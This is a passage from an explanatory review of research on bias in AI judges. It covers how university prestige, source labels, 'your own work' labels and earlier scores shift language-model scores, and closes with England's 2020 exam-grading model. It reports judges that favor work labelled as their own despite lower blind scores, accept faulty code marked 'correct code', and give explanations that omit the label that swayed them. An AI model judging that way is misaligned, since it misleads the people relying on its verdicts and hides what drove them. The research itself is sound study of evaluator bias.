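This is true for the experimenters, but the model was given one version at a time and had no indication that the university was invented or that other versions existed. Suppose researchers show a doctor the same chest X-ray twice, months apart, labeled first as a 25-year-old's and then as a 75-year-old's. The doctor worries more about a faint shadow the second time. The researchers know that the age gives no information about this image, because they assigned it at random. But the doctor is reasoning well, since age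 does help predict disease outside the experiment.

A university could play a similar role if it helps predict something the text leaves out, such as how carefully the authors collected their data. The model had to rate methodological rigor and correctness, among other things, so a reasonable judge might score the two versions slightly differently. The swap test shows that the university caused the difference in scores, but not that it was unreasonable for the scores to differ.

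Howell and colleagues answer one defense of the model, which is that an editor with limited space might reject a weaker-seeming paper in the expectation that a famous laboratory will submit a stronger one. They reply that the model had no queue of papers and no limit on how many it could accept. This answers that defense well, but a judge without a queue can still be uncertain about a paper's hidden qualities. Howell and colleagues also say that the difference in scores reflects "a prior attached to affiliation". Reasonable judges have priors too, so this one is a problem only if it was inaccurate or given the wrong weight.

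Kelley's formula shows why the size of the effect cannot settle this. If a judge follows the formula, changing the university changes the score by

(1 − reliability) × believed difference between the groups' averages

GPT-4o-mini's editor score fell by about 0.8 points. A judge that considers its reading 90% reliable would produce this drop if it believed that papers from the two groups differ by 8 points on average. A judge that considers its reading only 60% reliable would produce the same drop if it believed the difference was only 2 points. Both judges would get the same result in a swap test, even though the first may grossly exaggerate the difference and the second may be about right.

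Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, another OpenAI model, invent 8,000 short academic CVs, which give some idea of the model's associations with prestige and gender. Researchers at prestigious universities averaged 39 publications, compared with 15 at less prestigious ones. The model also gave tenure (a permanent post) far more often at prestigious universities, although in the United States tenure is more common at less research-intensive ones. It gave tenure to 55% of men and 31% of women, compared with national figures of 54% and 41%.

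These careers are only indirect evidence about the reviews. A different model generated them, and its prompt stated each university's prestige and each person's gender and race, which may have encouraged it to exaggerate the differences. The CVs also showed a large gender gap, while gender had a tiny average effect on reviews. A model can evidently reproduce a stereotype when writing a biography but make little use of it when scoring a paper.

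Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that, averaged over the nine models, highly ranked institutions won more often than lower-ranked ones by 7.8 percentage points in learning theory and by 5.9 points for datasets and benchmarks. We would expect the opposite if models used prestige to fill gaps in the text, because a reader cannot observe how a dataset was collected, while a theory paper's proofs are on the page. In a review of a paper on computational complexity, QwQ-32B even gave an author's MIT affiliation as a reason for high confidence.

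With only twelve papers in each subfield, the difference between 7.8 and 5.9 could be chance. Whether a judge should consider reputation also depends on what that judge can check, not only on what a perfect reader could. A weak model that detects it cannot follow a proof has some reason to consider who wrote it, as a person outside the field might. That reason weakens as models get better at mathematics, and it never applied to qualities such as spelling, which a judge can assess fully from the text.

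### How to separate prejudice from reasonable inference

Researchers could test whether an AI judge uses a university's prestige to estimate whether results are sound by giving the judge more direct evidence. They could attach an independent team's successful rerun of the analysis to some versions of a paper, or a computer-checked proof to a theoretical one, and then swap the universities as before. If the judge was using prestige as a substitute for such evidence, the swap should have a much smaller effect in those versions. An effect of the same size would suggest that the judge favors prestigious universities whatever the evidence.

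Researchers could also tell the judge that they assigned the university at random. Howell and colleagues' argument would then be valid given the judge's information, because the university would not be evidence about the paper. Any remaining effect could not be a reasonable inference. But if the effect disappeared, that would not prove that the original one was reasonable. The instruction might work by reminding the model to be fair, which could also reduce the effect in a prejudiced judge.

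Neither experiment shows how much weight AI judges should give prestige. To find out, researchers need real papers with their real authors and a trusted measure of quality, such as whether independent teams could reproduce the results. The AI judge would first score every paper blind. The researchers would then compare papers with the same blind score and see whether those from prestigious universities did better on the trusted measure.

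Suppose that among papers with a blind score of 7, careful checking puts those from prestigious universities at 7.2 on average and the others at 7.0. If a swap test on the same papers finds that the judge adds 0.2 points for a prestigious university, it uses the cue accurately on average, but if it adds 0.8, it exaggerates the difference by a factor of four. The comparison has to use papers with the same blind score. Prestigious universities may produce better papers overall, but if the text already shows everything that makes them better, the right adjustment is zero.

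## Whether judges respond to a source label as evidence of reliability

An AI judge that scores an answer higher because a label credits it to an expert may be using the label as evidence of quality, since experts are usually right. Kelley's formula makes this testable. If a judge follows it, a label's effect should favor the more reliable source, stay about the same from one text to the next, and shrink when the judge can check the work.

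The second prediction should be applied loosely, because a source can be good at one task and bad at another. A judge could reasonably trust a language model's answer to an economics question more than its account of a local chess club. But if a label helps one text and hurts another, some difference between the texts should explain why.

### Whether labels favor the more reliable source

Some results look like a sensible use of evidence. Marioriyad and colleagues asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to choose the better of two answers to a factual question or the better of two short stories, with 100 pairs of each. They put a source label on each text, ran swap tests, and measured how much more often a model chose the first text when it had the more favorable label. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labeled as an expert's and the other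 as coming from an unknown source. The advantage was 7 points for "human" over "unknown", 6 for "human" over "language model", and 4 for "language model" over "unknown".

The resulting order of expert, human, AI and unknown is roughly how a careful reader might rank the sources. But the expert label was tested only with GPT-4o, and only on factual questions. The lower part of the ranking also depends on a few verdicts per hundred pairs.

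The labels also included dates. GPT-4o favored factual answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950 by 30 points, but favored stories dated 2025 by only 16. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the figures were 37 and 14. A difference in this direction makes sense, because a 1950 explanation of a scientific question may be out of date, while a story from 1950 can be as good as a new one.

Labels that give little information about quality had little effect. Swapping "male" and "female" changed the rate by 6 points at most, in no consistent direction, and the effects of "black" and "white" were also small and mixed. We would expect this if the models used labels as evidence. However, developers also train models not to discriminate by sex or race, which could produce the same result.

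Other effects were far too large for a reasonable prior to explain. When the labels attributed one story to an educated person and the other to an uneducated person, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B favored the "educated" story by 74 points, meaning that swapping the labels changed at least 74 of its 100 verdicts. A label should have that much weight only if the judge learns almost nothing from reading the stories.

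The label "your own work" allows a more exact test because researchers can measure the quality of each judge's own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same pool of 200 one-sentence ideas about a story's events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked the 20 most useful ideas, and did so 30 times. Every model chose from the same sentences, so the selections contained none of the models' own prose. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing which model had made each one.

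Next, Chae and colleagues paired the judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed the judge each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher on average under the first label. Whether the label was true made no detectable difference.

This habit could be justified if a judge's own selections were usually better than other models'. For each judge, the table shows the blind scores it gave to its own selections and to other models' selections, alongside the effect of the label.

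| Judge | Blind score of own selections minus others' | Effect of "your own" instead of "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | +0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | +0.19 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.35 |
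| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.65 |

Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored their own selections clearly lower than the others when the source was hidden. Yet both gave a selection a higher score when it was labeled as their own, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest label effect of the ten judges. If the label stood for a track record, its effect in the last two rows should be negative. The judges could not see their earlier scores, so they may have misjudged their own ability. Even so, the label raised their scores when their blind scores supported lowering them.

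Chae and colleagues also tested the labels on 90 research proposals the models had written. On ten-point scales, the label "your own" raised novelty scores by 0.24 points and excitement scores by 0.21, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Both labels attributed the proposals to an AI, so a general belief that AI systems have bold but impractical ideas cannot explain this.

### Whether the effect is stable across texts

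The effect of a label can depend heavily on the topic. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccination mandates, climate policy and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800. All four models then rated every statement ten times, once without a source and nine times with a different source each time, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a named language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

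When no source was given, the models almost always agreed with the statements and so with one another. Average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 percentage points across all topics. On the three international politics topics, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. The Mistral model's 4.5-point drop on these topics was not statistically significant.

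The label's effect on DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement varied widely by topic. Agreement fell by 23.2 points on the war in Ukraine but rose by 1.2 points on the war in Gaza. Since each topic had the same number of statements, these figures imply a drop of about 50 points on Taiwan's sovereignty. The three international topics account for about half of the drop across all 24 topics. The label had no visible effect on environmental topics.

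Beliefs about the reliability of Chinese sources would not produce this pattern. In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China. But an unexpected opinion is, if anything, stronger testimony, because the speaker may have more to lose by expressing it. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement supporting public health care for everyone fell from 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", with the explanation that the statement did not match the American system.

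Germani and Spitale suggest that the models treat people as sharing their government's position and evaluate the statement from that position. They also raise the possibility that developers trained the models to repeat official views on sensitive subjects. Under either explanation, the model uses the label to decide whose opinion to apply rather than how far to trust the author. DeepSeek Reasoner changed its rating of a statement supporting Taiwan's independence from 50% to 0% when told that it had written the statement itself.

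The prompt partly encouraged this behavior by asking the models how much they agreed with a statement rather than how good it was. Judging essays or research papers is a different task, so the size of these drops is weak evidence of how nationality would affect a grade. The University of Zurich's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* (2025), a press release about the study, also reports that the models trusted humans more than other AI systems. That difference was tiny. Compared with giving no source, attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by less than one percentage point in three of the models and raised it slightly in o3-mini.

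Popov asked three current models to score the quality of writing from 0 to 10. He used four texts he had written himself: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample answer to an economics exam question, and part of a popular book. The filename was either "Document" alone or "Document" followed by "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". He repeated every combination of model, text and filename 152 times, which produced 10,944 scores.

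The effect of an AI name on scores varied by judge. Compared with the plain filename and "Sergey", the three AI names lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the question was about the quality of the writing, the Chinese name "Chen" lowered the average score by only about 0.05 points relative to "Sergey" for Claude and Gemini, and did not lower it for GPT.

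These averages are a poor predictor of the effect on a single text. The next table shows how many points each model added when the filename named its own family instead of one of its two rivals.

| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Book | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Chess | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
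| Average | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The label "Claude" lowered the scores of two of the texts by about half a point each and raised another's by three quarters of a point. These effects nearly canceled out, so Claude's average of −0.10, which looks like mild modesty, understates how much the label changed individual scores. An author usually submits one text, so a gain for someone else's text doesn't make up for a loss on theirs.

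Popov measured how much of the label effect carries over from one text to another. He first averaged each label's effect over all the texts, which gives the persistent part. The rest is specific to the text. For Claude, the persistent effects had a standard deviation of 0.11 points and the text-specific effects one of 0.22. Squaring these gives the variances, so the persistent share is

0.11² / (0.11² + 0.22²)

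or about one fifth. Popov's unrounded figures are 19% for Claude, 57% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 62% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Four texts are too few to estimate these shares well, and the 95% interval for Claude runs from 10% to 88%. Popov therefore repeated the experiment with his 90 AI-written texts. The shares were similar, at 18% for Claude, 64% for GPT and 63% for Gemini, and Claude's interval narrowed to 13% to 26%. All three models scored these texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human names. Claude had favored AI names in the first experiment, but the two experiments did not compare exactly the same filenames.

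A small check Popov ran with the exam answer makes it unlikely that Claude treats the texts differently because it expects Claude models to be better at exam answers than at popular books. In the main setup, adding "Claude" to the filename raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score from 3.56 to 4.25. When he ran the same model through Anthropic's own software, again with the text in the prompt, the scores were nearly identical, at 5.57 and 5.58. When the model opened the text as an uploaded file, the label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. A belief about how well Claude answers economics questions should not depend on how the model receives the text. The check covers only one model and one text, so it needs repeating.

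Some texts' scores may move more than others because Claude gave one of three scores, 3.5, 4.5 or 5.8, in 76% of its replies. If a text is on the border between 3.5 and 4.5, a small nudge can change its score in many of the 152 repetitions, while a text that consistently gets 4.5 will hardly move. This can explain why the size of the effect differs, but not why the same label raises one text's score and lowers another's.

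*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, suggests another kind of instability. When Gemini chose between two stories labeled "human" and "unknown", it picked the first story in 85 of 100 pairs, and in 79 when the labels were swapped. With the labels "language model" and "unknown", it picked the first story only 58 and 53 times.

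The midpoint between the counts for the two label arrangements fell from 82 to between 55 and 56. If each label affected only how far the model trusted one author, the midpoint would have stayed roughly the same, because the stories did not change. Mentioning an AI seems to have made the model more inclined to pick the second story, regardless of which story the AI had supposedly written. The usual measure would miss this effect because it includes only the difference between the two arrangements.

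### Whether the effect shrinks when the judge can check the work

A judge can check a factual answer against facts it has learned, but it has no comparable standard for a story. Marioriyad and colleagues found that labels generally had more influence on judgments of stories. Across all labels and models, swapping the labels changed the choice rate by about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. When the labels were "human" and "language model", the swap changed GPT-4o's choice rate by 16 points for stories and 6 for factual answers. This fits the idea that judges rely more on labels when their own assessment is less certain. But the study did not measure the models' accuracy on either task, and the models may also have treated human authorship as more important for a story.

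Computer code is a better test because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to problems from a programming contest for beginners. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The judges read the problem and the program, reasoned about the program and decided whether it was correct, but they could not run it.

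Moon and colleagues then added a comment at the top of each program. One set of comments attributed the program to an expert, another attributed it to a beginner, and a third consisted only of the words "correct code". The table shows the percentage of Python programs that four judges accepted, with the figure for correct programs first and the figure for incorrect ones second.

| Comment | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
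|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 36.9 | 79.7 / 36.5 | 64.2 / 19.3 | 49.0 / 16.5 |
| Expert | 84.6 / 39.2 | 81.3 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 18.7 | 46.2 / 16.5 |
| Beginner | 79.6 / 29.0 | 76.0 / 32.2 | 53.2 / 13.2 | 49.5 / 15.1 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 / 49.0 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 83.3 / 41.9 |

The expert comment changed some verdicts. In one example, a judge rejected a faulty program for counting prime numbers, then accepted it once a comment attributed it to a code expert. But the expert comment changed the acceptance rates in the table by at most about 3 points, and not always upward. The beginner comment had a larger effect on every judge except Llama, and usually made judges less likely to accept both correct and incorrect programs.

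The comment "correct code" had by far the strongest effect, raising Llama's acceptance of correct programs from 49% to 83% and of incorrect ones from 17% to 42%. Trust in reliable sources doesn't easily explain this, because the expert comments also vouched for the program, with phrases such as "guarantees a correct solution", yet had much less effect than this anonymous one. Since the judges had to end their answer with "correct" or "incorrect", the anonymous comment may have worked partly by suggesting one of those words.

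The wording also makes the beginner result hard to interpret. The beginner comments included a warning that the program might contain errors, so the judges may have reacted to the warning rather than to the author's inexperience. A cleaner test would state only who wrote the program.

These programs were easy to check in principle, but the judges checked them poorly. Even without a comment, GPT-4o accepted 37% of the incorrect Python programs. A judge that misses so many errors has some reason to consider who wrote a program. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labels still matter when a judge can tell whether the work is right.

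Moon and colleagues tried to make one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, more thorough by having it write test cases for each problem and then work through the program with them, still without running it. This nearly eliminated the effect of the beginner comment on Python programs. But the "correct code" comment still raised acceptance by 8 points for correct programs and 7 for incorrect ones. The extra step also lowered Gemini's overall accuracy from about 72% to 67%. A better test would let the judge run the program, since no comment about the author should change its verdict once it has seen the program fail.

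### Whether the judges say that they used the label

In the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, an expert label changed GPT-4o's choice rate by 18 points, but the model's explanations never cited the label as a reason. They cited the qualities of the answers instead. This doesn't prove that the model used the label badly, since the prompt asked for a brief reason and told it to consider correctness and clarity. But someone whose answer lost to a supposed expert's would read that the other answer was clearer, and wouldn't know to dispute the label's influence.

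Models sometimes mention labels that have little or no effect on their verdicts. On factual questions, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choice rate by only 3 points. It mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations on factual questions but in only 13% on stories, even though the education label determined most of its verdicts on stories. How often a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor measure of the label's influence.

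The reasoning can also look sound when the verdict is wrong. Moon and colleagues describe a judge that properly analyzed incorrect programs but still accepted them after a comment claimed that they were correct or written by an expert. DeepSeek Reasoner's explanation showed the label's influence more openly, stating that it rejected the statement on Taiwan because of what a Chinese person should believe. This makes the mistake easy to see but doesn't improve the judgment.

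### Evidence or association

GPT-4o's preference for experts over unknown sources and for recent factual answers fits a rational use of evidence, and the suspicion of beginners' code may too. In each case, the favored source probably produces better work on average. None of these experiments measured how much better, so even here the direction of the effect is reasonable but its size may not be.

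Several results don't fit the idea that judges treat a source label as evidence of reliability. Judges whose own work was worse still preferred work labeled "your own", Claude's preferences reversed from one text to the next, an anonymous "correct code" label swayed judges, and some ratings depended on what a Chinese or American author would be expected to think. Association could explain many of these results, as well as many that do fit. In the text that models learn from, "expert" often appears near praise, "beginner" near mistakes, and a country's name near its government's positions. A judge that follows such associations will look rational wherever they happen to match the quality of the work.

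Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a judge information that contradicts the usual association. For example, they could tell it that in a certain contest the beginners' programs passed more tests than the experts'. A judge that uses labels as evidence should then favor the beginners, whereas one that follows associations would probably still favor the experts.

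## How an earlier score changes the next one

Once an AI judge has scored a draft, that score becomes part of the draft's reputation. Like the author's university or a label such as "beginner", the score comes from outside the text, but it is more direct evidence about the text than either of those. Revision weakens that evidence, because the score describes the earlier version.

An earlier score reaches the next judgment when the software running the judge includes it in the new prompt. For example, one model writes a draft and a judge scores it. If the score is below the pass mark, the writer revises and the judge scores again. The program may send the judge the old score in a log of earlier rounds or a line of metadata. Some developers avoid this. The judge in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gets a separate prompt for each rating, with nothing from earlier rounds.

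An anchor is a number that people see before making a judgment and that pulls their judgment toward it. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found a similar effect in most of the language models it tested, though the effect was weaker in larger models and in those trained to reason.

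Unlike a number spun on a wheel of fortune, a past verdict usually gives some information about the work. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested how such a verdict affects reviewers. In the study, 133 reviewers, mostly graduate students, each reviewed one of 19 machine-learning papers. About half saw a note on the first page that a leading conference had rejected the paper. On average, these reviewers scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than reviewers of the same papers who saw no note.

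### The same text with and without a history

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a comparable test on AI judges. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for 20 competent but unexceptional texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative pieces and answers to factual questions. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 then scored the texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.0.

Each text appeared unchanged in three conditions. The first prompt gave no history, and the second said that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. They kept the score below the pass mark because accepted work would not be resubmitted. With 100 repetitions at each of four settings for the randomness of the model's output, the experiment took 192,000 requests.

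The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

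Seven of the eight judges gave reliably lower scores, although the drop was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect, and its rise in acceptance could be chance. The average change in Claude's scores had a 95% interval from −1.14 to −0.25, and the change varied widely between texts. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

The effect also depended on the kind of text. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers. Judges may find code reviews easier to check, but this is a guess because there were only five texts of each kind.

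Some texts already scored close to 5, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise, but this doesn't explain the whole effect. Among the 60 combinations of judge and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 in the first condition, 50 still fell, and the average change was −0.23.

Calling a text a revision generally had a smaller effect than giving the full history. In an older experiment from *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed six judges an improved answer with or without its revision history. Four judges scored it slightly higher with the history and two slightly lower, which also suggests that judges don't automatically penalize revisions. But Kapetanovic and colleagues added the attempt number and the prior score together, so we can't tell from their main experiment how much of the drop came from the score alone.

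### Whether the judges weighed the earlier score

If a judge treats an earlier score as evidence, its mark should depend on what that score was. Suppose it would give a text 4.2 based on the text alone, and it gives the earlier score a fifth of the weight. An earlier score of 0.5 would lower its mark to 3.46, which fails, but an earlier score of 3.5 would lower it only to 4.06, which passes. A judge that gives the same mark in both cases is reacting only to the fact that an earlier score exists.

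Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 changed GPT-4.1's probabilities for its next score on one creative text. With no history, the model gave a probability of about 93% to a score starting with 5 and 7% to one starting with 4. With any of the prior scores in the prompt, it gave almost 100% to a 4, with practically no difference between them. The researchers call this a threshold-like response. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of it, and the two larger Llama models showed little or no change.

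This is weaker evidence against careful weighing than it looks, because the first digit can't distinguish 4.0 from 4.7. GPT-4.1's marks with a prior score averaged 4.36, so it must have been using decimals. Without a history, the text averaged 5.00. A judge that gave the prior score a quarter of the weight would have marked it 4.0, 4.25, 4.5 and about 4.7 in the four cases. These marks average 4.37 and all start with 4, so a careful weigher might have produced the same first digits.

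A second test, on GPT-4.1's scores for a summary, is more informative because it measured how the whole score changed with the prior one. It also tried two prompts as possible remedies. One required the model to analyze each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring, and the other warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

| Prompt | Average with no history | Average with a prior score | Change | Rise in mark per extra point of prior score |
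|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the ordinary prompt, the value of the prior score clearly affected GPT-4.1's scores. A judge that gave the prior score 27% of the weight would have averaged about 3.77, close to GPT-4.1's actual average of 3.82. On this text, GPT-4.1 behaved much like a judge weighing evidence.

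With the warning, the value of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the new score still dropped. A draft that had nearly passed with 3.9 lost about as much as one that had scored 1.0. This is the clearest sign that judges react to the mere presence of a history. It is hard to defend as weighing evidence, since a near miss should count much less against a draft than a 1.0. However, the prompt still included the attempt number and the word "revision", which may have caused some of the drop.

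Step-by-step analysis made the drop larger and the mark more sensitive to the prior score. Neither remedy reduced the total effect, but the test covered only one model and one text.

Whether a judge averages in the earlier score or subtracts a flat penalty matters when a draft goes through several rounds. Suppose the pass mark is 4.0 and a revision deserves 4.1, but its previous version scored 3.0. A judge that gives the old score a fifth of the weight will mark the revision 3.88 and fail it. If the same draft returns with that 3.88 attached, it will get 4.06 and pass. A judge that instead subtracts 0.4 points for an earlier failure will give a revision that deserves 4.3 a 3.9 every time, so a draft that has failed once must deserve at least 4.4 to pass.

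### How much movement was reasonable

The researchers didn't tell the judges that the prior scores were random, so "Prior score: 2.0" looked like evidence that an earlier evaluator had found serious problems. If two equally reliable evaluators score the same text independently, the best estimate is the average of their scores, so a judge might reasonably move its own score halfway toward the earlier one.

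By that standard, the observed changes are modest. The random scores averaged about 2.0. If the texts averaged 4.2 without a history, GPT-4.1's drop of 0.41 points implies that the earlier score carried a little under a fifth of the weight, and Claude's drop implies about a third. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a similar experiment with people, in which reviewers of medical grants saw random scores presented as other reviewers' scores. Nearly half changed their own scores, and all but one of those moved toward the scores they had seen.

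There are two reasons to give an earlier score less than half the weight. It describes the draft before revision, and if the same model produced both scores, they may contain the same mistakes. *The Benefit of Additional Opinions*, a study of how people use advice, notes that extra opinions improve accuracy less when they are correlated.

The objection shows that some movement was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why some judges' scores moved more than others'. Kelley's formula implies that a weaker reader should rely more on an earlier score. Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, yet its scores barely moved, while Claude's moved more than any other judge's. Confidence may matter more than ability. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which even accurate models followed anchors when their confidence was low, while confidently wrong models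 resisted them.

A second judgment is meant to find out whether the revision is good enough, and even a reasonable adjustment for the earlier score can defeat that purpose. A developer who wants the old score to count should add it after the judge has scored the revision.

### Wrong labels in a real system

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip also ran a test on real data from a system that checks whether message campaigns follow the rules. People had labeled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The original classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had classified 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

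GPT-4.1 first judged the 222 cases that the classifier had got wrong. It corrected 48 of them with no history in the prompt, but only 25 when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, a 48% drop. Telling GPT-4.1 only that it was looking at a revision did not reduce the number of corrections, which was 51.

For the other 219 samples, the researchers replaced the classifier's correct label with a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-4.1's correct answers fell from 167 without a history to 150 with the wrong label. It switched 17 of those 167 (10.18%) to the wrong label it had been shown.

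The warning worked better here than on the summary. In the second group, GPT-4.1 got 163 samples right whether or not it saw a wrong label, and it switched only seven of its correct answers to that label. In the first group, the warning protected GPT-4.1 only partly. The model made 66 corrections without the old label and 50 with it. Step-by-step analysis raised corrections to 82 when the label was absent, but the model still made only 50 when it was present. In the second group, GPT-4.1 was less accurate with step-by-step analysis than with the ordinary prompt, whether or not it saw the label.

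These figures measure the harm from wrong labels but not any benefit from right ones, because every label that GPT-4.1 saw was wrong. With no history, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 samples, almost exactly as many as the classifier, so the classifier's labels are worth considering as a second opinion. GPT-4.1 made 52 mistakes on samples that the classifier had got right, and the classifier's real labels might have prevented some of them.

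### When an earlier mark helps human examiners

Kapetanovic and colleagues claim that earlier scores can help people whose own ratings are noisy, citing *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026). That study found that language models predicted smokers' ratings of messages about quitting more accurately when they had a profile of each person and seven of that person's earlier ratings. This shows that past ratings help models predict a person's other ratings, but the study didn't test whether they help the person judge.

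School exams provide better evidence. In 1979, Roger Murphy had senior examiners mark scripts a second time. Their marks differed from the originals by 2.74 on average when they could see the first examiner's marks and comments, and by 5.51 when they couldn't. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* gives two possible explanations for closer agreement of this kind. The first examiner's notes may help the second find the best mark, or the first mark may simply influence the second.

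To separate these explanations, researchers need to know which marks are more accurate. In *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had 32 examiners re-mark 280 scripts in several ways and estimated each script's true score by averaging several blind marks. Examiners who reviewed the original marking came closer to this estimate than those who marked blind, even though the estimate came from the blind marks.

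The examiners could see the first examiner's annotations as well as the mark, whereas GPT-4.1 and the other AI judges received only a number, with no reasons they could check against the text. One examiner preferred seeing the original mark because it gave some assurance that nothing had been overlooked. The examiners were also told to change a mark only if they couldn't justify it.

The most accurate method in Ofqual's study was to have two examiners mark a script blind and then discuss any differences. This put 86% of marks within two of the estimated true score, compared with 74% of the original marks. Each examiner learned the other's mark only after settling on their own.

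## Whether knowing a student's school or background makes a grade more accurate

Trained people mark exams and essays, so education often has a trusted mark to compare a score with, which research papers rarely have. Researchers can therefore check whether information about a student's school or background brings a grade closer to a human examiner's. In 2020, the government canceled exams in England because of the pandemic, and a statistical model used such information to produce grades for the whole country. The model was far simpler than a language model, and the exam regulator Ofqual published its rules in full, so we can trace how a school's record affected one student's grade.

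### How England graded exams that nobody sat

A-levels are the exams many English students take at about 18, and university offers often depend on the results. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the model replaced the exams. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students from strongest to weakest.

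The teachers' grades were too generous to use directly. Of these grades, 13.9% were an A*, compared with 7.7% in 2019, and 37.7% were an A or better, compared with 25.2%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would perform on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so students with cautious teachers would have lost out. But earlier research had found that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings and used the teachers' grades only for small classes.

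In their place, the model used the school's results in the same subject from 2017 to 2019. It adjusted them if this year's class had done better or worse than earlier classes in their GCSEs, the exams students take at about 16. For each grade, the share of students expected to achieve it or better was

predicted share = past share + match rate × (national expectation for this year's class − national expectation for past classes)

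The national expectations were based on how students across the country with similar GCSE results had done in the subject. The match rate was the share of the school's students with GCSE results on file, either this year or in the past, whichever share was lower.

Ofqual then assigned the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, starting with the top student. In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past students had received an A*. The new class of 35 had slightly better GCSE results, which raised the prediction to 7.9%, so the top three students got an A*. The next five got an A. Finally, Ofqual moved the grade boundaries slightly to bring the national results in each subject close to a national prediction.

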